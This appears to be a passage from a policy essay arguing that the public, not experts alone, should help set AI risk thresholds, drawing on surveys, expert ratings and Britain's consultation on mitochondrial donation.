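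In February 2025, the minister Peter Kyle wrote to the Commons science committee that AISI's narrower focus matched what the public expected of it. The surveys can still be used to check this claim. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey three months earlier, 58% of respondents said they had experienced financial fraud that might have involved AI, which fits AISI's new work on crime. But half were worried that language models would produce biased content, slightly more than the 47% who worried about harmful content. The survey therefore supports adding crime to AISI's remit more strongly than it supports removing bias.

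Longer exercises let people think before they answer. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP, 2023) asked members of the public to help rank the risks of AI. It found that they cared more about good governance than about any one risk, and that they worried about relying too much on technology that nobody fully understands. Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI, which said it would consider them in its wider work on public input but did not promise to act on them (Citizens Foundation, 2023). *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a later forum on AI agents that involved several companies. An institute could use the same methods to ask about its own priorities.

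### Who should set risk thresholds

The main argument for involving the public is about who sets risk thresholds. Tests can estimate how large a risk is, but how much of it to accept is a value judgement, and the people who bear the risk should have a say. Experts alone should therefore not set the level at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model.

This argument is weakest in its description of testing. When AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra attack a simulated company, it measured the model's ability, not the risk it posed. Estimating the risk would require judging how many criminals would use the model, how well real targets defend themselves and how much damage would follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a possible risk threshold, under which a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of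 economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Nobody can yet measure that reliably, so developers mostly use capability thresholds.

Uncertainty about how test scores relate to risk makes public involvement both more important and more difficult. Experts make contestable judgements when they infer risk from test scores, and people who could comment only on the final limit would come in too late to question those judgements. But a citizens' panel would have no firm estimate to discuss. Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to harms such as discrimination, because a model's performance alone does not reveal them (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

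The claim that acceptable risk is a value judgement is much stronger. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can work out whether a reactor meets those limits, but they could not have set the limits by measurement. The specialists convened by AISI and the OECD agreed that setting thresholds involves many value judgements, and warned that expressing thresholds as numbers can hide this.

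There is also a strong case that people who bear a risk should have some say in it, but they can be hard to identify. A pathogen made with the help of an American model could kill people in countries that had no part in building or testing the model, and a British citizens' panel would not represent them. A strict threshold can also harm patients by delaying a drug that AI might help discover, so these patients should be heard alongside the people the threshold protects.

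The conclusion rules out leaving thresholds to experts alone, but a minister could still set them after hearing from experts and the public. Most experts seem comfortable with something like this. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists in AI and AI policy to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Having panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people set thresholds scored 1.08, compared with −0.42 for governments alone and −1.43 for companies alone.

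The specialists were less keen on consulting everyone. They rated input from academic and research institutions at 1.43, from companies at 1.12, from the people most affected at 1.04 and from the general public at 0.66. They may be right that researchers have more to contribute, but they also have an interest in thinking so.

Current practice is closer to the option they liked least. Under the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, developers set their own thresholds, "with input from trusted actors" (Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of zero for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, because it found no evidence that the company had done so. AISI used the "Critical" level from OpenAI's framework to judge GPT-6.2 Astra.

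In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing a technology's benefits against its harms (Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should do the same for AI through democratically legitimate processes, and that companies should hold public consultations in the meantime.

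### Ministers, urgency and organised groups

British ministers answer to an elected parliament, so one could argue that the process is already democratically legitimate. Voters can remove a minister who sets a reckless threshold but cannot remove a citizens' panel, which is a good reason to leave the final decision with ministers. Ministers still have reason to ask the public first, because they can learn little from an election fought on taxes and hospitals about how much biological risk people would tolerate from a chatbot. British ministers have also not set any thresholds. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, half the public said that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% said they did.

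Some of the specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed feared that the public lacked the technical knowledge to contribute. That would be a serious objection to letting a public panel design a test of elicitation, but it is a weaker objection to letting one discuss thresholds. The panel would need to judge, for example, how much extra help for a would-be poisoner is worth accepting in a model that also helps thousands of chemists. Experts can explain the likely consequences in a day or two, but their training does not make them better at the moral part of the question. DSIT's latest survey of public attitudes found that 73% of adults wanted scientists to take an active role in "informing public policy debates" (DSIT), which scientists could do without making the decisions themselves.

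Urgency is a better objection. OpenAI published its rating of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after AISI started testing the model. No panel could have met, heard evidence and reached a view in that time. But a panel could have discussed the threshold months before, so that officials only had to apply it. Ministers would still have to act first and consult afterwards when a danger arose that nobody had foreseen.

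The hardest problem is keeping organised groups from dominating a consultation. Companies can pay staff to answer every consultation, and campaigners can send in thousands of identical replies, while most people never hear that a consultation is open. An open invitation may achieve little; the OECD's drew only 45 respondents. Choosing people by lot and paying them for their time makes it harder for organised groups to pack a panel, but whoever writes the panel's briefing papers gains considerable influence. An institute would need to have critics as well as AI companies check those papers, as the Maryland researchers did with theirs.

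Britain's dialogue on mitochondrial donation shows how a regulator can consult the public. The treatment uses a donor's egg to stop a mother passing on certain inherited diseases, and in 2012 it was illegal to offer it to patients. Ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research, to find out what the public thought. The HFEA held workshops that met more than once, commissioned a representative survey, met patients and ran an open questionnaire. Questionnaire respondents were more hostile than those in the representative survey, so the questionnaire alone would have understated public support. In 2013 the HFEA reported general support for the treatment, provided it was strictly regulated. Parliament voted to allow it in 2015.

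Experts assessed whether the technique was safe enough to consider, the public discussed whether it was acceptable, and elected politicians decided. AI thresholds could be set the same way, but several of the conditions that made this possible are missing. The HFEA asked about one procedure for an identifiable group of patients, whereas a frontier model has a very wide range of uses. No clinic could offer the treatment until Parliament acted, so the three-year process made families wait but exposed nobody to an unapproved treatment. An AI developer can release a model in Britain while a panel is still deliberating. The HFEA could also publish the scientific evidence, but some of what AISI knows about weapons would have to stay secret even from the panel.

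AISI could start with a narrower question that changes more slowly than the models, such as how much additional help a model can give with a biological weapon before stronger safeguards are needed. A panel could discuss this using published trials and invented examples. Ministers would then set the threshold and publish their reasons, explaining any departure from the panel's view.
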